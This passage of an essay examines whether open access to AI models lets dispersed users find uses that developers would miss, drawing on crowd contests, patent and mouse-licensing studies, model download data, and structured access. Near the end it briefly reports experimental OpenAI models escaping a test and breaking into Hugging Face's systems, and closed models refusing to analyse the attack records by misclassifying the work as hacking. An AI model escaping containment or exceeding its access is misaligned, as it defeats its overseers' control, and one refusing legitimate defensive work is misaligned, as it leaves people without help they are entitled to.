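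At Muji, a Japanese retailer, furniture and other products based on users' ideas had on average five times the sales revenue of designers' products after three years, and six times the gross margin, according to the Rotterdam School of Management. They were also much more likely to survive the three-year trial period. Actual sales are better evidence than a forecast, but these figures cover only the ideas that Muji chose to sell, and some customers may have bought the products because they liked the thought that other customers had designed them.

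*Crowd Evaluation and Idea Selection for Implementation* (2019) points out that organisations struggle to identify the promising ideas in a large pool of suggestions. A company that receives 10,000 suggestions may discard the best one. AI users avoid part of this problem, because a clinic that invents a useful method can adopt it without waiting for a developer to pick it. Other clinics still have to hear about the method and recognise that it is good.

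### Outsiders who solved companies' problems

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the board that judged the entries, insisted that the answer had to come from astronomy. John Harrison, an obscure carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a clock. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) opens with this story and then studies a modern equivalent.

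They examined InnoCentive, a website where companies post scientific problems, usually anonymously, and offer a prize for a solution. Between June 2001 and January 2005, 26 companies posted 166 problems, most of which their own laboratories had tried and failed to solve, in some cases for years. Up to 80,000 people had registered, of whom 14,659 downloaded at least one full problem statement and 993 submitted a solution. The companies judged that 49 of the problems, or 29.5%, had been solved.

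An earlier working paper on the same problems, *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007), gives examples. One company saw a pathology in a drug study that neither it nor the leading toxicologists it consulted could explain. A protein crystallographer solved the problem within weeks, using methods routine in her field. Another problem concerned a polymer for delivering a substance. The winners were an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin and an industrial scientist.

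More generally, people were more likely to win if they considered the problem to be further from their own expertise. Lakhani and colleagues put the increase at 10% for problems completely outside the solver's field. Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute this to the different assumptions and methods that outsiders bring. They also found that women did significantly better than men, and suggest that scientists kept at the edges of the establishment are less bound by its habits of thought. They add that women may have entered only when they were surer of their answer.

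The InnoCentive figures also allow a rough check on the search formula. Each problem attracted ten submissions on average. If all submissions were independent and equally good, a 29.5% success rate would imply that each had about a 3.4% chance of solving the problem, and doubling the number of submissions would raise the success rate to about 50%. But Lakhani and colleagues found that the number of submissions had no significant effect once they accounted for other factors. A wider range of scientific interests among the people a problem attracted did increase the chance of success. An increase of one standard deviation in that range (a measure of how much it typically differed between problems) raised the probability of a solution by 39%.

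One would expect this if people from the same field tend to fail in the same way. The evidence is limited, though, because a larger group usually has a wider range of interests, and 166 problems are not many for separating the two effects.

The study is also relevant to whether a developer could rely on a few well-chosen testers. The company with the toxicology problem had already consulted the people it thought best placed to help, and it would have had no reason to invite a crystallographer. 3M's teams reached people in surprising fields by going from one specialist to the next, but the InnoCentive companies had no such chain of specialists to follow.

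The 29.5% does not measure how much better outsiders are than laboratories, because companies posted only the problems they had failed to solve themselves. Lakhani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparable success rate for work inside a laboratory. About two-thirds of the solvers who answered a survey had a PhD, so they were not ordinary members of the public. The findings about individual winners depend on that survey, which only about 40 winners answered. Two of the working paper's four authors also worked for InnoCentive.

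InnoCentive also differs from the search for uses of AI because its companies had already worked out what problem they wanted solved and described it in two or three pages. Finding a new use for a model often starts when somebody notices a problem that it could solve. Outsiders may be even better at noticing such problems, because they have them, but this study did not test that.

### The theorem about diverse groups

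Supporters of diversity often appeal to a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). Jeppesen and Lakhani cite it to help explain who won on InnoCentive.

In Hong and Page's model, a problem has many possible solutions, each with a value, and exactly one is best. A solver starts from some solution and improves it until their method can take them no further. Another solver then carries on from there, and the group stops when no member can make an improvement. A solver's ability is the average value of the solutions they reach alone. Hong and Page make three main assumptions:

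- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution short of the best, the pool contains somebody who can improve on it.
- One method has higher average ability than all the others.

Lu Hong and Scott Page conclude that a randomly chosen group will do better than an equally large group of the most able individuals, provided that the groups and the pool they are drawn from are large enough.

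For example, suppose there are ten starting points, and the ablest solver reaches the best solution from eight of them but gets stuck at the other two. In a very large pool, many people will use exactly the same method as this solver. The top-ranked solvers will then all be identical, and a group of them will get stuck at the same two points. Adding a weaker solver who succeeds from only four starting points, including those two, would let the group reach the best solution from all ten. A large random group will almost certainly include such a person.

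Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation. They placed 2,000 random values between 0 and 100 around a ring and gave each solver three step lengths for looking ahead to find a higher value. Groups of the ten best solvers reached about 92.6 on average, while groups of ten random solvers reached about 94.5. The best solvers had similar step lengths, so they tended to stop in the same places.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked the result. She gave a counterexample showing that the theorem was false as published, though an extra condition easily fixes it. Her more serious objection was that the corrected theorem is trivial. The assumptions guarantee that, for every obstacle, somebody in the pool can get past it, and the proof then fills the "best" group with clones. On her reading, the theorem establishes only that a group containing every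 necessary method does better than many copies of one insufficient method. She also argued that the simulation demonstrates a benefit of randomness in a search procedure, which is very different from a benefit of diversity among people.

Thompson is right that the theorem can prove little. Hong and Page assume that for every inadequate solution, the pool contains someone who can improve on it, which is the point in dispute. A real laboratory can also hire people who differ from one another. Later simulations in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) weaken the general slogan too, showing that the result depends on how random the problem is. In Hong and Page's ring, a good value at one point doesn't help predict the value next to it, so doing well on one such problem is weak evidence of doing well on the next. When Grim and colleagues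 made the values vary more smoothly, groups of the best solvers could do better than random groups.

The model still helps show why the most able group may not be the most varied. But premise 2 has to rest on evidence such as InnoCentive's, which doesn't depend on the theorem. Jeppesen and Lakhani accept a point from Page's later work, that a new perspective has to be relevant as well as different. Most of the 80,000 registered users were different from the companies' scientists, but very few of them solved anything.

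### What happened when two technologies opened up

In the studies so far, companies asked outsiders for help. Two natural experiments bear more directly on concentration. In each, an outside authority made an existing technology more widely available, and economists could compare it with similar technologies whose terms of access had not changed.

The first concerns laboratory mice. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the rights to two important kinds of genetically engineered mice, one that developed cancer readily and one that let researchers switch off a gene in chosen tissues. DuPont set conditions on their use, including a claim on commercial products that might result. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that made it much easier for academic scientists to use the mice and share them with colleagues.

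*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared citations before and after the agreements to the papers that first described the affected mice, using papers about unaffected mice as a control. Citations to the affected papers rose significantly, and much of the increase came from scientists who were new to these mice and from new lines of research.

A second, larger experiment began in 1956, when the Bell System, which ran most of America's telephone network, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge. Many of the 7,820 patents had uses outside telephones. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later citations to Bell's patents with citations to similar patents from other companies. It found that other companies' follow-on inventions, measured by these citations,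 increased by about 17%. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

However, the increase occurred only outside telecommunications equipment. Bell still made its own equipment and bought very little from anyone else, so a competitor with a free licence had almost nobody to sell to. The settlement kept Bell out of other industries, so companies there could use the patents without facing Bell as a rival.

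These two studies are the best support for premise 2, because they measure what changed when more people gained access. They are also evidence against the objection that outsiders only repeat what the owner was already doing, since in both cases a good part of the new work was in areas where the owner had not been active.

The comparison with AI has limits. The new users were scientists and companies with laboratories and training, and their work reached others through papers and patents, so the condition about sharing was largely met from the start. Citation counts measure the amount of follow-on work but not its value. In both cases the technology already existed when the terms changed, so the studies cannot show how much an AI company would spend on its next model if it expected to have to share it. An increase of 17% is substantial but not transformative, which is consistent with the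 original owner and its licensees already finding many of the uses.

### Downloads of open-weight models

The Hugging Face Hub, the main website for sharing open-weight models, has the nearest thing to a record of what people do with them. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed its download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day, to reduce the effect of automatic processes. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, which gave them access to records outsiders cannot see.

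The site held 1.88 million models. Over a million of them had fewer than 200 downloads each and together accounted for 2.4% of all downloads. Another 2,875 models, about 0.15% of those on the site, accounted for 49.6%.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of model downloads. Their share then fell sharply, while the share of developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, when two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, took 14% of downloads of recently created models.

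The fall in concentration followed the release of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Thousands of people made adapters for it, small files that teach the model a particular artistic style or subject. Within about a year, image generators of this type rose from under 1% of all downloads to 20%. This is the clearest sign in the data that outsiders did something with a model that its developers had not. But many of the adapters differed only slightly from one another, and a new artistic style is a modest new use.

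Other outsiders repackage models. They convert the files into more convenient formats or store the weights less precisely, so that a model fits on a cheaper machine. Three such groups accounted for more than 22% of the downloads of recently created models. Repackagers rarely discover uses themselves, but they let many more people try a model and look for uses.

Longpre and colleagues describe downloads as at best a proxy for use. Some software automatically downloads a particular old model whenever programmers test their code, and nobody uses it. More important for premise 2, the records don't include what a model was used for. If a thousand companies used one popular model for a thousand different purposes, the records would show extreme concentration. They would also make a thousand nearly identical adapters look varied.

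The records also mostly cover small models. In 2025, half of all downloads were of models with no more than about 406 million weights, although a few enormous models raised the average to 20.8 billion. Frontier models are far larger than the typical download, so the popularity of small models is weak evidence of what the public would do with the most powerful ones.

Having many developers does not make them independent, either. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, counted 418 general-purpose models released up to February 2025 by more than 150 organisations. Nearly half came from small or occasional producers. But three countries produced 83% of the tests that developers use to compare models. That figure is approximate because the researchers used a language model to infer where each test's authors worked.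 If most developers tune their models to the same tests, they are searching in much the same direction, and the *n* in the formula is smaller than the number of organisations.

### Whether all the failed attempts matter

The value of a search depends on its best finds and on how many people take them up, not on the typical attempt. A critic can fairly conclude from the million neglected models that wide access mostly produces duplicates and rubbish, but that doesn't count against premise 2.

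Suppose 100,000 people each spend an hour trying to make a model do something new, and their time is worth $20 an hour. The search costs $2 million. One person finds a method that saves each user $50 a year, and everyone else fails. If 200,000 people adopt the method, it saves $10 million a year, five times the cost of the whole search, including the failed attempts. If the finder keeps it private, it saves only $50 a year. The search recovers its cost within a year if at least 40,000 people use the method.

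If half the failures were copies of one another, a discovery would be less likely, but nothing else in this calculation would change. Rediscoveries also add little, unless the first finder didn't share the method. In that case, a second person who finds and publishes it may contribute more than the first. The several groups who independently found step-by-step prompting illustrate this.

Downloads could be concentrated in a small number of models because people try many and then adopt the few that work best. But the same pattern would appear if people chose famous names or whatever their software installed by default. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to start with valuable applications, trace each one back to whoever first tried it, and check whether the developer had already thought of it and how long it took to spread. Until somebody does this for a good sample,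 the case that dispersed users find a large share of AI's uses will depend mainly on evidence from outside AI, about mice, patents and furniture.

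## Whether AI systems will take over the search for uses

The evidence for premise 2 is about people, such as scientists who work with mice, cyclists and players of a text game. A critic can accept all of it and reply that people no longer have to do the searching. A developer can run thousands of copies of its best model as agents, which work through tasks on their own, and have them look for uses. The developer would still have a small staff, but only its computing power would limit the number of searchers.

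If this is right, restricted release wastes much less than the decentralised-creativity argument implies. The company with the best model could try out uses without having to foresee them. It would also search better than outsiders, whose weaker models would mostly find uses it had already found.

Copies of one model have the same weights, though, so they tend to miss the same things. Like users who copy one another, 1,000 copies may find no more than a much smaller number of independent searchers would. A developer can reduce the overlap by giving the copies different instructions and documents. But if a use depends on something only ward nurses know, no copy can find it until someone supplies that knowledge. Whether AI systems can take over the search therefore depends largely on whether a company can collect what people know.

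### A theory of why AI favours the centre

Hayek thought that no central body could collect the knowledge dispersed among individuals. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that sufficiently powerful AI could change this. Their main example is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers.

A café's success depends partly on effort that no contract can specify in advance, such as the time a manager spends learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. How much effort she makes depends on what she would have left if she fell out with headquarters. If she owns the shop and the ovens, she could run the café alone, but if headquarters owns them, she would have nothing to fall back on and so has less reason to learn local tastes.

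Central ownership has an advantage too, because headquarters can coordinate the cafés. Let *v* be the value of a little extra effort by a manager who works with headquarters on her café alone. Coordinating both cafés multiplies this value by λ. Without headquarters, she could get only a share α of it. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, her reward for the extra effort is

λ*v*/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, and *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if she owns hers.

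The fractions come from the Shapley value, a standard rule that divides a joint gain according to what each party adds to every possible grouping. The first reward is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. For example, if a manager could get a fifth of the value alone, coordination must raise the value of her effort by more than 60%. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns everything, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more efficient.

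Now suppose, as Hayek did, that the manager cannot pass her knowledge on to anyone else. A second café is useless to headquarters without the knowledge of the person who runs it, so λ no longer affects the comparison and local ownership is always better. λ matters again if AI can learn the neighbourhood's tastes from sales records and conversations. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call such knowledge "alienable", meaning that its holder can transfer it to somebody else.

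AI also lets headquarters process more information. For *N* cafés, of which headquarters can handle only *K* at once, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at a fifth, λ must exceed about 4.8 if headquarters can handle 25 cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all 100.

Their early evidence comes largely from shops. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to its head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Both companies ran a known business better, but neither example involves finding a new use for anything. The theory is also about who should own assets and make decisions, so applying it to the search for new uses takes an extra step.

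Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also name exceptions that cover much of that search. They accept that AI does worse with rare situations and idiosyncratic preferences, and that local decisions may work better in periods of innovation. They argue that AI will improve at rare cases and the human advantage will shrink. That may well happen, but it is a forecast, and the chapter explicitly assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work.

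The economist Avi Goldfarb thinks the knowledge could just as easily flow the other way. In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that a café chain's headquarters also has plenty of unspoken knowledge, for example about marketing and supply. A café owner with powerful AI might get that expertise without joining a chain. Goldfarb cites a 2025 field experiment in which individuals with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it.

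His reply depends on wide access to the technology, which he expects if several models compete and regulation permits open ones. The theory therefore can't settle the dispute over concentration. Knowledge will tend to flow to the centre if only headquarters has the best AI, but may flow outwards if café owners have it too.

### Mathematics as the best case for central search

The most impressive example of a search run inside a laboratory is OpenAI's. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by a model it had not released. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model had some success with about 9% of the problems. The average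 result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who told Scientific American that such claims are unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

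The results are easier to check than the account of how OpenAI got them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because a sign error in one had also invalidated two that depended on it. OpenAI later corrected others.

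Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that it is the proof the paper describes. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

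These results are remarkable, but mathematics suits this kind of search unusually well. Mathematicians have spent centuries writing down the questions they want answered, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who reads it. Someone looking for uses of a model usually has no such list of problems and no such test. A proof may also have no immediate use. Commentary collected in thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the result that may matter most in practice is a new method of multiplying matrices, an operation that takes up much of the world's computing. It adds that nobody has yet found a case where the method is faster.

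Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself. These problems were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the objection becomes much stronger, because a model that can pick promising questions is closer to one that can notice unmet needs.

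Users with ordinary access have made discoveries too. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), Meta said in October that mathematicians had solved five open problems using its Muse Spark model through a regular chat window. That is far fewer than the 372 that OpenAI reported, but the two efforts used different models and an unknown amount of human work, so we can't tell from these numbers which way of searching is better.

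### An enzyme system found in San Francisco and Copenhagen

An example from biology is less clear-cut. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first results of a research group formed by the company in the spring. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic said that Claude had found something resembling it with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists.

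About 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for closer study. One agent noticed short repeating pieces of DNA beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic estimates that the work would have taken an expert weeks or months.

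A few days later, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen questioned whether Claude had made the discovery independently. The Irish Times carried a New York Times report on the dispute, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The Copenhagen group says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude while using the model for research. Anthropic denies that the discovery came from the group's work.

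If the group is right that its findings reached Anthropic's search, dispersed scientists made the discovery and a central company collected it. That would be a case of the transfer to the centre that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe, here through conversations in a hosted service. If Anthropic is right, its agents took less than a day to spot something that specialists had worked on for years. That would support central search, although the specialists had already found the system. Amodei also said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

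Nobody knows what the enzyme system does, so nobody has found a use for it yet. Anthropic's historical examples show how far apart discovery and use can be. Scientists discovered restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular sequences, as part of the immune systems of bacteria. Researchers later realised that these enzymes could be used to splice genes from one organism into another. The agents could find a pattern in a database by themselves, but people have to carry out the laboratory experiments that might reveal what the enzyme system does.

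### Uses that only a user can judge

The cost of checking proposed uses largely determines where central search works. Suppose a developer's agents propose 100,000 uses of a model at $1 each, and 100 of them are valuable. If a computer can test each proposal for ten cents, the search costs $110,000, or $1,100 for each valuable use. If someone in the right trade has to spend an hour checking each proposal, at $50 an hour, the search costs $5.1 million, or $51,000 for each valuable use.

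| How the developer checks proposals | Total cost | Valuable uses found | Cost of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A computer tests all of them | $110,000 | 100 | $1,100 |
| People in the trade test all of them | $5.1 million | 100 | $51,000 |
| A model discards 95%, and people test the rest | $350,000, plus the cost of the filter | 80 | About $4,400 |

The figures are invented, but the last row shows how central search could spread beyond mathematics. If a model can throw out 95% of the proposals while losing only 20 of the good ones, people would have to test only 5,000. A model that knows hospital routines from textbooks could probably reject many useless proposals for nurses before any nurse saw them.

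For some uses, a filter of this kind has little evidence to use. Whether a summary of a patient's night is useful depends on what the nurse taking over already knows, how much time she has and whether she trusts it. She may not know whether it is useful until she has tried it for a week. Programming is much closer to mathematics, since a developer can run a program and see whether it works. Drug design is somewhere in between, because a laboratory can measure whether a molecule binds to its target, but only testing in patients can show whether a treatment is worth its side effects.

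Like the mountain bikers, the nurse can do this testing at almost no extra cost, during a shift she would be working anyway. A developer would have to pay for her time, or give her access and watch what she does, which would again mean relying on dispersed users.

### Crowds, models and ideas that resemble one another

*The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2024) compared ideas from a crowd with ideas from people working with a model. The researchers' public contest for business ideas that reuse materials and reduce waste attracted 125 participants. The researchers produced a second set of ideas by prompting GPT-4. Three hundred outside evaluators then rated a selection from both sets.

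The crowd's ideas were more novel, both on average and among the most novel entries. The AI-assisted ideas scored higher on financial value, environmental value and overall quality. The crowd produced the novelty that supporters of decentralised creativity expect, but evaluators rated the less novel ideas higher overall, so the results do not fully support either side. As in the baby-products contest, the evaluators were guessing at the ideas' value, without evidence from use.

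The researchers also found that the model's ideas were better when they told it to make each new idea different from the previous ones than when they asked for each idea separately. This suggests that a developer can make copies of a model search more widely by coordinating them. A scattered crowd cannot easily coordinate itself in this way.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the crowd's lead in novelty may have disappeared. The unreleased model's results in mathematics give reason to doubt that models can only produce conventional ideas. But producing an original proof is different from producing an original business idea, and the contest does not show how well a current model would do at either.

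Help from a model can also make people's own ideas more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories written with those ideas to be more creative, and the least creative writers gained most. Each writer therefore had a good reason to accept the help, but the stories written with it resembled one another more than those written without it.

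This experiment is old too, but better models would not necessarily remove the effect, because a stronger model might give everyone the same better idea. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 language models on open-ended requests and found that models from different companies often gave very similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, most compared time to a river or a weaver.

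Such similarity weakens dispersed search as well as central search, because a large crowd needs its members to search independently. Suppose people try only the uses a model suggests, and each model has a 30% chance of suggesting a particular valuable use. If everybody relies on one model, the chance of finding that use is 30%, whether there are a thousand users or a billion. With five models that succeed or fail independently, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, but it stays at 30% if all five miss the same uses.

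Users bring their own problems, which protects some of the variety. A nurse and a builder will get different answers from the same model because they ask about different work. The risk to variety is greatest when people ask a model what they should use it for, and smallest when they start with a specific annoyance. *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (2025), a theoretical analysis of chatbots, suggests that even the differences between users may shrink. In its theory, chatbots reduce the advantages people have over one another from knowing different things. They also let people tackle more questions, which would widen the search, and the theory does not measure which effect is larger.

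Wide access to a single dominant model may therefore produce much less variety than one would expect from its number of users. A supporter of decentralised creativity has reason to want several independently developed models as well as many users. Open weights may not provide that independence if developers train their models on the outputs of other developers' models, as American officials accuse Moonshot of doing.

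### Whether people will keep sharing what they know

A central search that depends on dispersed knowledge needs people to keep supplying that knowledge. In the café model, a manager learns about her neighbourhood because she profits from what she knows. Once headquarters can copy that knowledge, she has less reason to learn anything new. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that centralisation could weaken the incentive to invest in human skills.

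People may also keep what they know to themselves. *Hivemind* (2026), a design for sharing unspoken knowledge within organisations, argues that a central store could make this problem worse, because writing knowledge down takes effort and people's willingness to do it depends on trust. It proposes a federated system instead, in which no single server holds everyone's knowledge. It cites evidence that employees share more when their employer monitors them to help them develop, while monitoring meant to deter them has no significant effect. The designers built a prototype but did not measure whether organisations benefited.

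Mathematics already has disputes of this kind. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were working on the Navier–Stokes problem before OpenAI announced its solution. They allege that the company accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million of computing power finding a solution, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). OpenAI denies this. In a less serious dispute, experts told Scientific American that two of the results OpenAI announced in August built on recent mathematical ideas without citing them properly. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade.

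The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), observes that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. He fears that researchers will respond by no longer sharing promising directions, and that this will do lasting damage to the field. If that happens, a company could answer many existing questions first but leave itself with fewer good ones later.

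A company that searches centrally may also keep its findings to itself. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, but it has not published the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. This is a sensible precaution for a proof of this length, but other mathematicians cannot check or use the work in the meantime. Sutherland has also asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model could not solve, which would show others where the method fails.

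OpenAI has not given up on outside researchers. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents earlier results from an internal OpenAI model, also describes a programme to give 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to the company's best ChatGPT models. The programme is good publicity and may win future customers, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI believes. But it costs the company far less to let 100,000 experts try a model on their own problems than to learn what each of them knows.

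## Whether finding uses requires the weights

The 100,000 scientists and mathematicians in OpenAI's programme will work through OpenAI's service and never hold a model's weights. The same is true of ChatGPT's other users, who numbered 1.2 billion a week in September 2026, according to OpenAI. They are trying one company's models on a very wide range of problems. A critic can therefore accept that dispersed users find uses the developer would miss, and still reject premise 3 on the grounds that those users need access to a model but don't need its weights.

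The history of step-by-step prompting supports the critic. The players who discovered it did not have GPT-3's weights, and many reached the model only through another company's game. But they just had to type requests and read the answers, and finding some other uses requires more than that.

### What each kind of access allows

| What a user wants | Hosted access | A copy of the weights | A use this could lead to |
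| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Yes | Yes, with enough hardware | A clerk catches delivery dates in the wrong box |
| Connecting tools | Yes | Yes | A farm links a model to its soil sensors |
| Fine-tuning | Only what the developer offers | Any method and any data | A translator adapts a model to a dialect with few written texts |
| Studying internals | Only tests the developer agrees to run | No limits | A researcher finds a warning sign of invented references |
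| Private data | The data goes to the host | The data can stay in the building | A hospital summarises patients' notes |
| Offline use | No | Yes | A ship's engineer diagnoses a fault at sea |
| Refused topics | The developer decides | The holder decides | A security team analyses the code used in an attack |
| Price | A charge for each request | A large fixed cost | Occasional experiments if hosted, or sorting a national archive if owned |
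| Permanence | Until someone withdraws the model | As long as the files and hardware last | A ten-year study uses the same model throughout |

The first two rows cover most of the uses that people are likely to find in their own jobs, and looking for these is usually cheaper with a hosted model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 3.6 cents, so a thousand failed attempts cost $36. If a server able to run a large open-weight model costs $250,000, its owner would have to make about seven million such requests before the server became cheaper than Fable, even with free electricity and no staff. Owning the hardware makes sense for heavy, steady use, which normally comes after someone has found a use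 that works.

Private data is a more serious obstacle. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". A hospital whose rules forbid such storage can't let its nurses try Fable on real patients' notes, so nobody there will discover uses that depend on those notes. The hospital could run an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

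Providers also retire hosted models. Google Cloud's *Claude Fable 5* says that Google will retire the model no sooner than 8 June 2027, one day short of a year after its release. A year is plenty of time to discover that a model is good at checking invoices, but a medical researcher who wants to assess every patient in a long study with exactly the same model needs longer.

Offline use requires a local copy of a model, but that model rarely needs to be a frontier one. A ship is unlikely to carry a server that can run Kimi K3, so its engineer would probably use a much smaller model.

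### Lending out the tool and keeping the weights

Some of the other limits in the table come from how developers have chosen to run their services, and developers could relax them without publishing weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both information, because people can copy and alter its weights, and a tool, because it can write an essay or sort messages. Publishing the weights gives people both. Under structured access, the developer lets people use the tool but keeps the information needed to rebuild it. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

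The arrangement needs two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may use the model and for what. The developer can build them into the software or enforce them through procedures such as vetting customers. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting round the first kind by retraining the model or building their own version.

Anthropic's models show why a developer might want to give people access to a model while withholding its weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two differ only in their safeguards, so anyone who downloaded Fable's weights would also have the model behind Mythos.

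Shevlane argues that publishing only part of a model doesn't solve the problem. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive answers, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't generate anything unless they found a substitute for the missing code, which then gave them full use of the model. No partial release would have allowed only the good uses.

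He hoped that better hosted services would recover some of the benefits of open source. A developer could review a user's proposed fine-tuning and then carry it out. A researcher could send the developer a program that examines the model's internals, and the developer would run it and return the results. Or the developer could give trusted researchers deeper access.

This would help people who already know what they want to change or measure. It suits exploration less well, because researchers choose each test based on the result of the last. If the developer takes a week to approve each test, a series of 50 will take about a year, while someone with the weights might finish in a few days. The researcher also has to explain the purpose of each test to a reviewer, which is hard when the idea is still a hunch. Such a hunch is an example of von Hippel's sticky information, which is again a reason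 for people to do the work themselves.

A developer can also forbid a use that turns out to be important. Shevlane reports that OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe, those it banned and those it judged case by case. OpenAI wanted to stop outside developers from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, though its documentation suggested that a chatbot limited to mathematics would probably be acceptable. In November 2022, OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT.

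OpenAI's rule therefore discouraged outsiders from exploring what became the company's best-known product. OpenAI had safety reasons for the rule, and GPT-3 was less reliable than the model behind ChatGPT. The case also gives defenders of concentration some support, because the small group that controlled the model did find the use. The rule probably delayed chatbots for the public by a year or two and left fewer of them competing.

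Defenders can run into such limits too. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) says that leading closed models refused to analyse the attack records because their safeguards misclassified the investigation as hacking. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote the article, works for Reflection, which signed the open letter of July 2026, and his account is second-hand. Even by his account, Hugging Face needed a model that wouldn't refuse the task, and another company's hosted model might have worked as well. Someone with a downloaded copy doesn't have to rely on such a company existing.

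### Access and control in handheld computers

The economics paper *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (Boudreau, 2010) examines a similar choice in handheld computers, the forerunners of smartphones. The owner of an operating system could grant access to it by letting independent manufacturers make devices that ran it, as Palm did when it licensed its system to Sony. Or the owner could go further and give up control of the system. Psion moved in that direction in 1998, when it put its operating system into Symbian, a company it owned jointly with phone makers.

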